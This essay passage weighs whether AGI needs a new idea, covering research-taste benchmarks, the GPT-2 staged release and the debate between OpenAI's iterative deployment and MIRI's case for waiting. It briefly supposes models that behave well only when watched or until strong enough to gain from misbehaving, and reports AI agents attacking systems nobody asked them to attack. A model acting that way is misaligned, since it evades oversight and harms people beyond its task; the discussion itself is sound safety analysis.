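With $e=0.001$, the formula gives 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 tokens. But it assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, and reasoning models often notice an error and go back. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, which would have had almost no chance of success by this calculation. The case for learning from video does not depend on the formula, though.

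Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks large language models are the wrong starting point because they learn to imitate what people wrote. He wants agents that pursue goals in the world and keep learning from the consequences of their actions. Yet people who believe in scaling often cite his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), which argues that general methods able to use more compute eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Genewein and colleagues qualify that argument, noting that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic domain, including chess, and that the breakthroughs came from finding ways to search less.

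François Chollet shares Sutskever's concern with sample efficiency. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. A system that wins a game after thousands of years of practice may be very skilled without being very intelligent. His test, ARC, consists of small coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. Language models did badly on it for years, but in December 2024 OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, scored about 76 per cent under the contest's spending limit. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough, but not AGI.

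A smaller group thinks the field lacks a theory. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, argues that progress towards AGI is "theory-limited rather than data- or scale-limited". He thinks an AGI must be able to create and improve explanations without limit, and he regards many current systems as highly competent but not very intelligent.

One of Thomas's two main arguments is that observation alone cannot establish what causes what. Suppose people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often. The same figures could arise if lighters caused cancer or if smoking led to both, but confiscating lighters would save lives only in the first case. Fitting a model to the figures cannot distinguish the two cases, however much data there is. This is a standard mathematical result, but it applies less directly to language models than Thomas suggests. Their training text includes reports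 of experiments, and models that run code or operate tools can make a change and observe the result.

His other argument is that training adjusts the weights of a network whose design stays fixed, so pre-training and reinforcement learning can only choose among the possibilities that the design allows. Changing the design takes an engineer. This is true, but the range of possibilities is enormous, especially for a model that can write programs and keep notes, and nobody has shown that general intelligence lies outside it. And if the engineer is itself an AI system, the fixed design is no longer much of a limit.

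The critics who think something is missing disagree about what it is. Several want a system that keeps learning while in use and needs fewer examples, so that is probably the best guess at what a new idea would have to provide.

### A survey of researchers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scholarly society, surveyed its community for a study of the field's future. It received 475 responses, and AAAI (2025) reports that 76 per cent of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

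About two-thirds of the 475 respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 per cent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. They chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, for example, and 31 per cent chose AI with a physical body. The 76 per cent may therefore be a share of only those who chose the AGI questions, although Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* applied it to all 475. The study ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, when reasoning models were new.

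The wording of the survey question matters more than the sample. Hardly anyone at OpenAI proposes only to scale up 2025's methods. Brockman expects new ideas, and McGrew expected years of hard refinement, so either could have answered "unlikely" without contradicting himself. The survey shows a deeper disagreement about reasoning. Of those who answered that question, 61.8 per cent thought that symbolic techniques, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons at a human level. OpenAI's leaders do not seem to share that view.

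The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 70 per cent of these researchers opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, although 82 per cent wanted public control of any AGI that private companies developed. Opposing a pause is consistent with doubting the recipe, since a person who thinks AGI is far off has less reason to pause research because of it.

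### How the argument looks in 2026

Genewein and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, give some support to the view that an essential idea is still missing. They report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current paradigm, in which a model's weights stay fixed after training, is not enough for human-level AGI. They list continual learning, much longer working memory, and sound decision-making in interactive environments among the missing capabilities.

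However, they call these "evolutions" of the current paradigm and reserve "paradigm shifts" for more dramatic changes, such as a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising networks. They think AGI needs some of the evolutions. They list paradigm shifts as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems, and recursive self-improvement. The routes can run in parallel, and they expect researchers to look harder for new paradigms if scaling hits a ceiling. Whether continual learning would complete the recipe or supply a missing idea is therefore partly a matter of labels. Two people disagree about more than labels only if they expect different results, for example if one thinks that adding memory and further training to a transformer will be enough and the other thinks it will fail.

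Sutskever's forecast that current methods would peter out had not come true a year later. AI systems constructed a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an external force, can blow up in finite time. They also proposed a proof, written in the proof-checking language Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Genewein and colleagues list both proofs among the things that took a great deal of compute in 2026 and might become cheap within a decade.

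These results count against the comparison with the over-trained student. One would expect that student to win contests but struggle with research, where there are no solved examples of the same problem to practise on. In mathematics, at least, models went on to do the research. The results are much weaker evidence about sample efficiency, because a system that needs vast experience to learn mathematics could still prove new theorems. Mathematics is also where one would expect reinforcement learning to succeed first, because automatic checking works best there. Sutskever's example of the alternating bugs was about everyday reliability, and a proof is little evidence of that.

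The way algorithms improve is also a problem for the view that AGI needs one big idea. Genewein and colleagues attribute the yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the combined effect of many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Enough small changes might supply what the critics think is missing without anyone being able to say when that happened.

### Whether AI could find the idea

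AI systems already do part of the work of AI research. If they can do more of it, they might find a missing idea by running experiments, even if no person thinks of it. Sutskever would then be right that an idea is missing, but OpenAI's schedule would still be correct. Pachocki's confidence that the present pace will last until recursive self-improvement is consistent with this possibility.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested one of the skills it would take, which they call experimental research taste: designing good experiments for a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from the results. To separate this from programming ability, they split the work between two AI agents. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it and reports back. The Researcher then designs the next experiment,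 and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or 120 hours have passed.

Jaffe and Sherburn created eight tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. They wrote them from scratch so that no solutions existed online. They recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to play the Researcher under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard.

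The main measure compares the chip time the model and the expert need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), although it refused one of the eight tasks. A run with it cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a run with an expert. The best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

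Models were reaching good solutions much sooner, but the quality of their final results improved more slowly. Measured against the experts' final scores, it doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. For finding a new idea, final quality may well matter more than speed.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas directly by having a model compare 540 final submissions with the published literature and sort them into four classes. "Tuned" submissions followed a known method with adjusted settings, "Composed" ones combined known parts, "Modified" ones changed the structure of a part, and "Invented" ones contained a part not found in the literature. None of the 540 was Invented, and neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful runs.

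The experts invented nothing either, which makes this result less damning. Their submissions were 20 per cent Tuned, 72 per cent Composed and 8 per cent Modified. A task that lasts 40 chip-hours and rewards a higher score is probably a poor place to look for inventions. The standard is also severe. A strict judge might have labelled even the transformer Modified, because researchers had already used attention, its central mechanism, in translation systems.

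The test was also easier than real research because every task came with a clear score and quick feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. In the best human runs, people first measured how much results varied between identical experiments, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn also worry that one chip is far below the scale of leading research. Judging by Sutskever's remarks about AlexNet and the transformer, the small scale may matter less for discovering an idea than for proving its value.

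Models are also getting better at predicting how experiments will turn out, which could make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same runs, and asked them to predict the scores. The models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the present trend, they would close 90 per cent of it by late 2030. Such predictions would be useful for small experiments, but they would not necessarily provide a theory.

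Choosing which problem to work on is a different skill, which TasteVal does not test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs (about 55), compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

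Sutskever described his research taste to Patel as a "top-down belief" about how intelligence ought to work, drawn from beauty, simplicity and the right kind of inspiration from the brain. Such a belief keeps a researcher going when experiments contradict it, because the cause may be a bug. TasteVal mostly rewards responding quickly to each result instead, and an automated researcher with that habit might abandon a correct idea after its first failure. Sutskever also doubts that many copies of one researcher would help much, since research needs people who think differently, and he thinks models resemble one another because they learned from the same data.

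The evidence from inside companies is mixed. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The lab's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the lab attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

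A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have had newer results in mind, or a looser meaning of the term, and an executive explaining faster releases has reason to be enthusiastic. Both accounts can also be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress would slow down without help, and AI could be contributing a great deal while the index rises at the same rate as before. The index could also rise at that rate if AI were contributing very little. To distinguish the two cases, a lab would have to give similar teams the same research problems, let only some of the teams use AI, and compare how far they got.

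## The case for releasing models step by step and learning from use

Companies have to decide how to release models while people still disagree about whether AGI requires a missing idea. OpenAI's policy is iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI explains its reasons most fully in *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025.

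### OpenAI's argument

In outline, the argument goes like this.

1. AI progresses continuously. The first AGI will be one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and there will be no sudden jump from solving toy problems to changing the world.
2. Nobody can foresee every hazard from theory.
3. Use in the real world reveals hazards that theory and laboratory tests miss.
4. Each system resembles the next closely enough for lessons about one to help with the other.
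5. Therefore, releasing a system helps its developer make the next one safe.

OpenAI states most of this outright. It never quite says that successive systems resemble each other, but it assumes this when it tells developers to "learn from the current system", which would be poor advice if the next system were very different. It also says that releasing models step by step gives society time to adapt and lets people use AI sooner, which would be benefits even if successive systems had little in common.

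OpenAI contrasts this with a discontinuous world, where AGI arrives in a jump. In that world, it says, "practicing for the AGI moment is the only thing we can do", and developers should treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power seems to call for. If any new model might make the jump, a developer learns little about the strong model by watching a weak one in use. But it can use a model that is probably harmless to practise handling a dangerous one, for instance by working out who decides whether to release it and how outsiders can test it safely.

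Even if AI progress is continuous and developers learn from each release, releasing models step by step may not make everyone safer. A release can teach a developer a great deal and still reduce safety if it does harm in the meantime or makes competitors hurry. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives ChatGPT as an example. OpenAI says that people in the field judged ChatGPT's release by whether they expected progress to be continuous. Mowshowitz replies that the release mainly set off a surge of interest in AI and spending on it, and helped turn OpenAI into a product company. People can welcome or regret those effects whether or not they expect continuous progress. A developer might also learn some of the same lessons at less risk by having only its own staff or a small group of testers use the model.

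"Continuous" can mean either that the technology improves smoothly over time or that each released model differs only slightly from the one before. Smooth improvement leads to small differences between models only if a company releases often. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, each new model would use about 21 per cent more effective compute than the last if a company released monthly, and a hundred times more if it released every two years. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little from its past ones (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

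A modest increase in compute could also bring a large change in risk. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1, among others, may each have been something like a jump. He expects the most important jumps to come later, when models become so capable that existing safety methods stop working. The same rise in capability would probably also make a failure more damaging. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has a similar worry and wants developers to hold back.

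### When OpenAI would restrict access

OpenAI does not say it will release everything, and it warns against assuming "alignment by default", the idea that current training methods will produce well-behaved models without special effort. It also calls insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future systems. This warning is sensible, but it weakens the argument for iterative deployment, which depends on those insights carrying over.

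OpenAI also expects some models may be too risky to release normally, even given their benefits. It might then test a model in a secure setting, limit access to trusted users, or restrict what the model can do. It might also release a technology the model developed but keep the model private. For example, a company could publish the design of a new drug without giving anyone access to the system that designed it. For open-weight models, OpenAI wants developers to consider how a malicious person could modify the model after downloading it, including by training it further.

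OpenAI had been more definite about its future caution two years earlier, in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It argued for releasing weaker systems first to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". People and institutions could then learn about AI and write regulations for it "while the stakes are relatively low". But OpenAI also said it was becoming more cautious as its systems came closer to AGI, and that its decisions would need more caution than many users would like. It said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the harms that might shift it.

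The 2023 argument therefore gets weaker as models get stronger, because developers can learn from early mistakes that do little harm, but later mistakes may do more. OpenAI also suggested that developers might at some point need independent review before training a new system, and that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast their compute grows. In the 2025 document, caution depends more on the measured risks of each model than on how near the company is to AGI. This difference matters because Brockman said in September 2026 that "we're into the AGI era now." If he is right, the extra caution that OpenAI promised in 2023 should already be in force.

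OpenAI had already written in 2023 that the first AGI would be "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", but in 2025 The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reported the continuous view as a significant revision. The article also pointed out, correctly, that this view suited OpenAI's commercial strategy. The main change in 2025 was in how OpenAI described its own past, particularly GPT-2.

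### What OpenAI did with GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that GPT-2 could continue a given opening for a page or more in fairly coherent prose. It usually took a few tries to get a good result. Even on familiar subjects such as Brexit, only about half of the model's attempts were reasonable, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

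OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI said it was not sure this was the right decision and called it an experiment. It knew that some other researchers could build the same thing, but hoped that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could publish one at first and give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

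A day after the decision, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who worked on language had reacted to it mostly negatively. Some said GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was only trying to get media attention. According to Nolan, OpenAI had given selected news outlets limited access to a demonstration version.

In May, OpenAI released a larger version and called its approach "staged release", which meant releasing a family of models gradually so that people could study each one and discuss its effects before the next came out. The models had 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's first posts gave slightly lower figures for the smaller ones.) *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says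 the time between releases was for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI also gave selected research partners access to the larger models before releasing them publicly.

### What nine months of staged release found

One of OpenAI's partners, a group at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed news articles written by GPT-2. In August, OpenAI reported that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged the GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a real propagandist would. OpenAI said results like this made it more cautious.

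By November the Cornell team had compared three sizes of the model. On a ten-point credibility scale, readers rated the 355-million-parameter model 6.07, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Size roughly doubled at each step, but the second doubling added much less credibility. OpenAI said this made it more inclined to release the full model, since the increase in credibility over what was already public seemed low.

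This is how iterative deployment should work if progress is continuous. The 774-million-parameter model was a good guide to the full one, at least in how convincing readers found its text. But a developer who asks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last can end up releasing a far more dangerous model after many small steps, without ever finding a reason to stop. Mowshowitz approves of iterative deployment only where the developer also uses it to decide when to stop. That decision requires some absolute limit as well as a comparison with the previous model.

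To study extremist propaganda, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and showed that it could then write synthetic propaganda for each. This confirmed that this misuse was possible, but not that anybody was doing it.

OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full GPT-2 model's output. A detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags if few posts are machine-written. Suppose that a machine wrote 1,000 of the 100,000 posts on a website, and that the detector is wrong about 5 per cent of posts of either kind. It will correctly flag 950 machine-written posts, but also 4,950 that people wrote, so about five in six flags will be false. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need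 to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, only about one in eleven flags in this example would be false.

The detection work also shows that lessons from one model apply only partly to the next. OpenAI found that larger models' text was harder to detect, and that training detectors on this text made them more accurate and robust. A defender who had only the small models could therefore start building a detector, but needed the large one to build a good one. Vanya Cohen, who had recreated an open version of GPT-2 soon after finishing a master's degree, told MIT Technology Review that by withholding the model, OpenAI was slowing research on countermeasures more than it was slowing people who wanted to copy GPT-2 (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019).

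OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of the smaller GPT-2 models it had released. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no working code or instructions. It had also seen useful applications, including a code completion program. OpenAI admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. People could run the smaller models without its knowledge because it had published their weights.

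Most of the specific findings about danger therefore came from partners' experiments, some of which tested the full model before its release. Public use mainly showed that nothing terrible was visibly happening. This supports giving researchers early access to a new model at least as much as it supports releasing the model to everyone.

### Whether the delay made a difference

A staged release works only if the developer controls when models of each size become public. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that an independent researcher, Connor Leahy, announced that he had replicated the model and intended to publish it in defiance of OpenAI. But as of OpenAI's August post, nobody had publicly released a full-size model.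 Hugging Face and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had chosen to stage their own releases, and the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator.

So OpenAI gained a few months, partly because other developers chose to cooperate. Larger models were already out when it released the full GPT-2 in November. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, told MIT Technology Review that staging had not been particularly useful for GPT-2, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent.

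Stability AI had less control over the release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022. The company first offered it as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) uses this case to argue that developers need to guard against leaks during a staged release. It also notes that substantial research on a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or sometimes years, so 12 days was not enough to learn much.

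Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later at Anthropic, looked back on the GPT-2 decision in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a passage in which he compares forecasting AI risks to financial trading, where people can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a model of GPT-2's class from scratch for about $20. If OpenAI had been right about the danger in 2019, withholding the model would only have delayed it, though a delay has some value if people use the time to prepare.

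### The dispute of March 2025

In its 2025 document, OpenAI cited GPT-2 as an example of the "outsized caution" that belongs to a discontinuous world, where AGI arrives suddenly. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and a signatory of the original GPT-2 announcement, objected publicly. Nolan quotes him saying that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and had foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared its lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for its caution. Brundage wrote that "none of it" had rested on a belief in sudden AGI.

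The 2019 announcement mostly supports him. The reasons it gives are fake news, impersonation and spam, with no mention of a sudden AGI. Two details complicate his account. In February 2019 OpenAI said only that it would discuss its strategy again in six months, and didn't describe the release as staged until May. Clark also told MIT Technology Review that August that if people succeeded in building AGI, they would need many "historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was generating some. This sounds quite like practising for the AGI moment, but people who expect gradual progress can also want practice, since it is easier to get while the stakes are low.

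OpenAI may have accepted part of the criticism. Mowshowitz quotes a version of the passage with the words "didn't release the model", but OpenAI's page now reads "initially didn't release", which is closer to what happened.

Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. He thought that a company that remembers GPT-2 as a case of excessive caution will come to treat concerns as alarmist and "just keep shipping" unless somebody has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. He called this a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. He has a point, because GPT-2's harmlessness does not show that the caution was a mistake. OpenAI did not know in February 2019 what people would do with the model, and releasing it in stages was a way to find out. Researchers who wanted the full model had to wait nine months, which was a real but limited drawback.

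Mowshowitz defends the GPT-2 release on similar grounds, saying that iterative deployment is meant to test whether a model is harmless while its developer can still turn it off. OpenAI had only part of that control over GPT-2, because it could cancel the next stage but could not take back the versions it had already published. A developer can turn off a model it hosts, so Mowshowitz thinks developers can responsibly move faster when they keep the weights.

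### Sutskever on showing AI early

Ilya Sutskever also signed the GPT-2 announcement. When he started SSI, he planned a "straight shot" to superintelligence, building it out of public view and selling nothing in the meantime. In the November 2025 interview, Patel asked whether this was still the plan, and Sutskever said "Maybe". He still saw merit in it, because a company that stays out of the market avoids daily competition and the difficult trade-offs it brings. But he thought the work might take a long time, and he had come to see more value in having powerful AI out in the world where people could see it.

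His main reason is that people find it very hard to imagine an AI much more powerful than the ones they know, and he thinks this is true even of most people who work on AI. He compares it to trying to imagine being old and frail. He concluded that "you've got to be showing the thing," because reading an essay about what AI will do has far less effect than watching an AI do it.

Sutskever predicts that when AI starts to feel powerful, its developers will become much more "paranoid" about safety, fierce competitors will cooperate on it, and governments and the public will want to act. His argument differs from OpenAI's hope of learning from use how to improve its next model, because he hopes that people will behave differently once they have seen what is coming. That could happen even if nothing learned from today's models applied to the next generation.

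It does not clearly require a general release, though. A public demonstration, or access for officials and researchers, might be enough. But when OpenAI published samples of GPT-2's writing in 2019, many specialists were unimpressed. People may need to use a system themselves, on their own problems, before they believe what it can do. Sutskever said only that his change of mind "may" affect SSI's plans. He also pointed out that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release, so the choice is about how powerful the first public system should be.

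### Aircraft and Linux

Patel thought there was a stronger reason for releasing AI gradually. He could not think of any other field of engineering where people had made a product safe mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and it is much harder to find a bug in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers. In both cases, he said, people put the systems into use, noticed failures and corrected them, and he saw no reason why AGI should be different.

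The comparison is good but limited, because improving a product this way works only if people can see its failures, survive them, and apply what they learn to the next version.

A plane crash is hard to miss, and investigators can usually find the cause by examining the wreckage and the flight recorder. Many failures of AI models are also easy to see, such as a wrong answer or a program that does not run, but some are hidden. If somebody uses a model to write a thousand fake reviews, the reviews work only as long as nobody notices they are fake. A model that behaves well only when it detects that people are watching would be even harder to learn from. If the developer hosts the model, it can at least search the records for signs of trouble.

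People could make aviation safer by learning from crashes because the damage from each crash was limited and regulators could ground other aircraft of the same type. Linux is more like an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the copies. Its developers publish fixes, and most users install them because they want their computers to be secure. But someone misusing a downloaded model doesn't want to install a safer version. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, correcting the next model would not stop the disease or undo the harm to its victims.

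Lessons from one release are also more useful when the next version resembles it. A new aircraft obeys the same aerodynamics as the old one, and a new release of Linux keeps most of the old code, so a bug fixed last year normally stays fixed. Developers train a neural network rather than correcting it line by line, and a new training run with different data or methods may bring an old problem back or create a new one. A model that works alone for days can also fail in ways that a chatbot could not. A company's general practices, such as monitoring use and responding to incidents, probably carry over better than facts about how a particular model behaves.

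Patel also gives too little credit to thinking. Aircraft designers can calculate the loads on a wing and test it to destruction before any passenger boards because they have a good theory of flight and materials. They also learned from crashes. OpenAI itself names aerospace and nuclear power as models for its layers of safeguards, and nuclear engineers cannot rely on frequent accidents to find their mistakes. Trager told Nolan that it makes sense to use every tool available, so he found it strange that OpenAI wanted to rely less on theory. OpenAI could reply that there is not yet much theory to rely on.

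The comparison works best for failures that are common, moderate and easy to notice, which make up a large share of what goes wrong with AI models now. For rare and catastrophic failures, developers have to rely more on testing before release and limiting access.

### Why the argument does not need a recipe

OpenAI's premises are that progress comes in manageable steps and that people can learn something from each step about the next. None of them is that present methods will lead to AGI, so a person who thinks an essential idea is missing can agree with them all. Sutskever agrees with a good part of them.

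New ideas in AI have often started small and taken years to reach full effect, though the discovery of a missing idea could still bring a sudden jump. OpenAI took about two years to prove reasoning at scale. In its 2025 document, it called the resulting models a "new paradigm" and said it wanted to learn how to make them safe by studying their use in the real world. This applied iterative deployment to a change of method, when experience with earlier models is least reliable. A cautious developer would start again with a weak version and a small group of users, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

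Someone can also believe in the recipe and still reject the argument for iterative deployment. If AI systems do more of the work of building their successors, the same methods could produce much bigger changes between releases. OpenAI said in 2023 that an AGI able to speed up its own progress might cause major changes "surprisingly quickly", and that it expected the final stages to go fast even if the beginning was slow. A company in that position would have less time to learn from each model, even though it knew how to build the next one.

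People who expect current methods to stall before reaching AGI have less reason to fear releasing today's models, but they should also expect to learn less from those releases about the system that eventually becomes AGI.

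## The case for holding back until understanding catches up

Because it is hard to predict what a new model will do, OpenAI favors releasing it in steps and watching what happens. Others see the same difficulty as a reason to hold back. Some of them want companies to stop building stronger systems until researchers understand them well enough to trust them. Others want companies to keep building, but slowly enough for safety research to keep up, which they call pacing. Both groups think AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's understanding of them. They disagree about how much time researchers need and whether researchers can learn what they need to know from today's models.

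### Why a good record may not be enough

In *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, a spokesperson for "Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated" tells people to ignore theoretical predictions. The spokesperson says that everyone who invested with Bernie Bankman got back 144 per cent of their money two years later. When a character called the Epistemologist objects that this reasoning still involves an assumption, the spokesperson replies that only somebody with elaborate theories about Bankman's hidden motives and finances could expect anything different in future.

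Those returns come to 20 per cent a year. A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so it can keep up such returns until new money runs short, and then it collapses. Suppose an investor is weighing two explanations of Bankman's record, that he is honest and that he is a fraud. By Bayes' rule, her odds after seeing the record should be

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{record})}{P(\text{fraud}\mid\text{record})}=\frac{P(\text{honest})}{P(\text{fraud})}\times\frac{P(\text{record}\mid\text{honest})}{P(\text{record}\mid\text{fraud})}$$

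The first fraction on the right is her odds before seeing the record, and the second compares how probable the record is under each explanation. A fraud who still has money coming in pays everyone, so she would expect this record from a fraud. An honest fund could produce it too, but might well have had a bad year by now. The second fraction is therefore below one, and the perfect record should make her a little more suspicious. She can work this out only because she has a theory of how investments behave.

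A developer whose models have behaved well so far has a similar problem. Training may have given the models good aims, or they may be too weak to gain anything by behaving badly. Both explanations fit the record, but they imply different behavior from a much stronger model. Anyone who says that the next model will be like the last is also relying on a theory, usually without stating it.

The comparison has limits. The record of AI models is not as clean as Bankman's, since in the summer of 2026 AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Badly trained models probably misbehave occasionally before they are capable enough to do great harm, so a developer who searches hard for misbehaviour and finds none has some evidence that its model is well trained. Theories about how a very capable AI would behave are also much less secure than the explanation of why Ponzi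 schemes collapse. Yudkowsky's Epistemologist says that people have to argue about how the world probably is, and should not let anyone end the argument by appealing to epistemology. This applies to pessimists too. They have shown that good behaviour so far does not settle whether it will continue, but they still need reasons to expect it to end.

### MIRI's case for waiting

The other part of the argument is that if a developer's forecast about a system far more capable than people is wrong, nobody may be able to correct the mistake. With a weak model, people notice the mistake and the developer corrects it. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which gives its author's views and not necessarily the whole institute's, applies this argument to iterative deployment. It argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction,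 people should wait to build it until they know how to avoid that.

OpenAI wrote that it treats safety as a science and learns from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". A MIRI author replies that scientists also use theories they have tested on other observations. One such theory is that more intelligent minds have a powerful advantage over less intelligent ones. As evidence, the author cites the last 50,000 years, during which many species of large animals died out around the time humans reached their region. Researchers could test the theory further by building AI systems more intelligent than people and competing with them. But if they think the result would probably kill everyone, the author writes, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway".

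The author also disagrees with OpenAI that continuous progress is reassuring. Forecasters usually call progress continuous when it follows the trend they would have extrapolated from earlier observations, and that trend can be extremely steep. OpenAI expected that within a few years AI would begin to make the world more different from today's than today's is from that of the 1500s. Predicting such a change would not make it manageable.

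OpenAI's longer-term plan is to use increasingly capable AI to help align superintelligence, though it concedes that this is "not yet proven". For the plan to work, AI has to become capable enough to solve the alignment problem before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe. MIRI points out that nobody knows where these two thresholds are, how far apart they are, or whether they are different.

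This is probably the best argument in the response, because it doesn't require that alignment be impossible or that models secretly mean harm. It is less decisive if AI can help with safety a little at a time, since a model that finds one flaw in a safety method is useful long before any model could solve the whole problem. OpenAI could answer that the thresholds are not single points and that it can stop if the help falls behind the danger, but it would have to measure both to know when to stop.

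The author concludes that when a company says it is creating something far more intelligent than people, and does not know how to control it, the burden of proof should fall on the company, not its critics. The company should have to show that the result will be safe. The author compares OpenAI's appeals to uncertainty with a tobacco advertisement from 1954 and a Mobil advertisement from 1997, both of which stressed what science did not yet know. This comparison is rather harsh, because those companies were casting doubt on evidence about products already in use, while OpenAI was discussing systems that did not exist. But in all three cases the company went on with its business in the meantime.

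### How much theory would be enough

The best reply to the argument for holding back is that theory without feedback has a poor record. AIXI and Goertzel's theory of general intelligence each took years of thought, and neither produced the systems people now worry about. Engineers developed their theory of flight while building and flying aircraft. If researchers stopped at today's models, they might develop a good theory of those models and still be wrong about the next kind.

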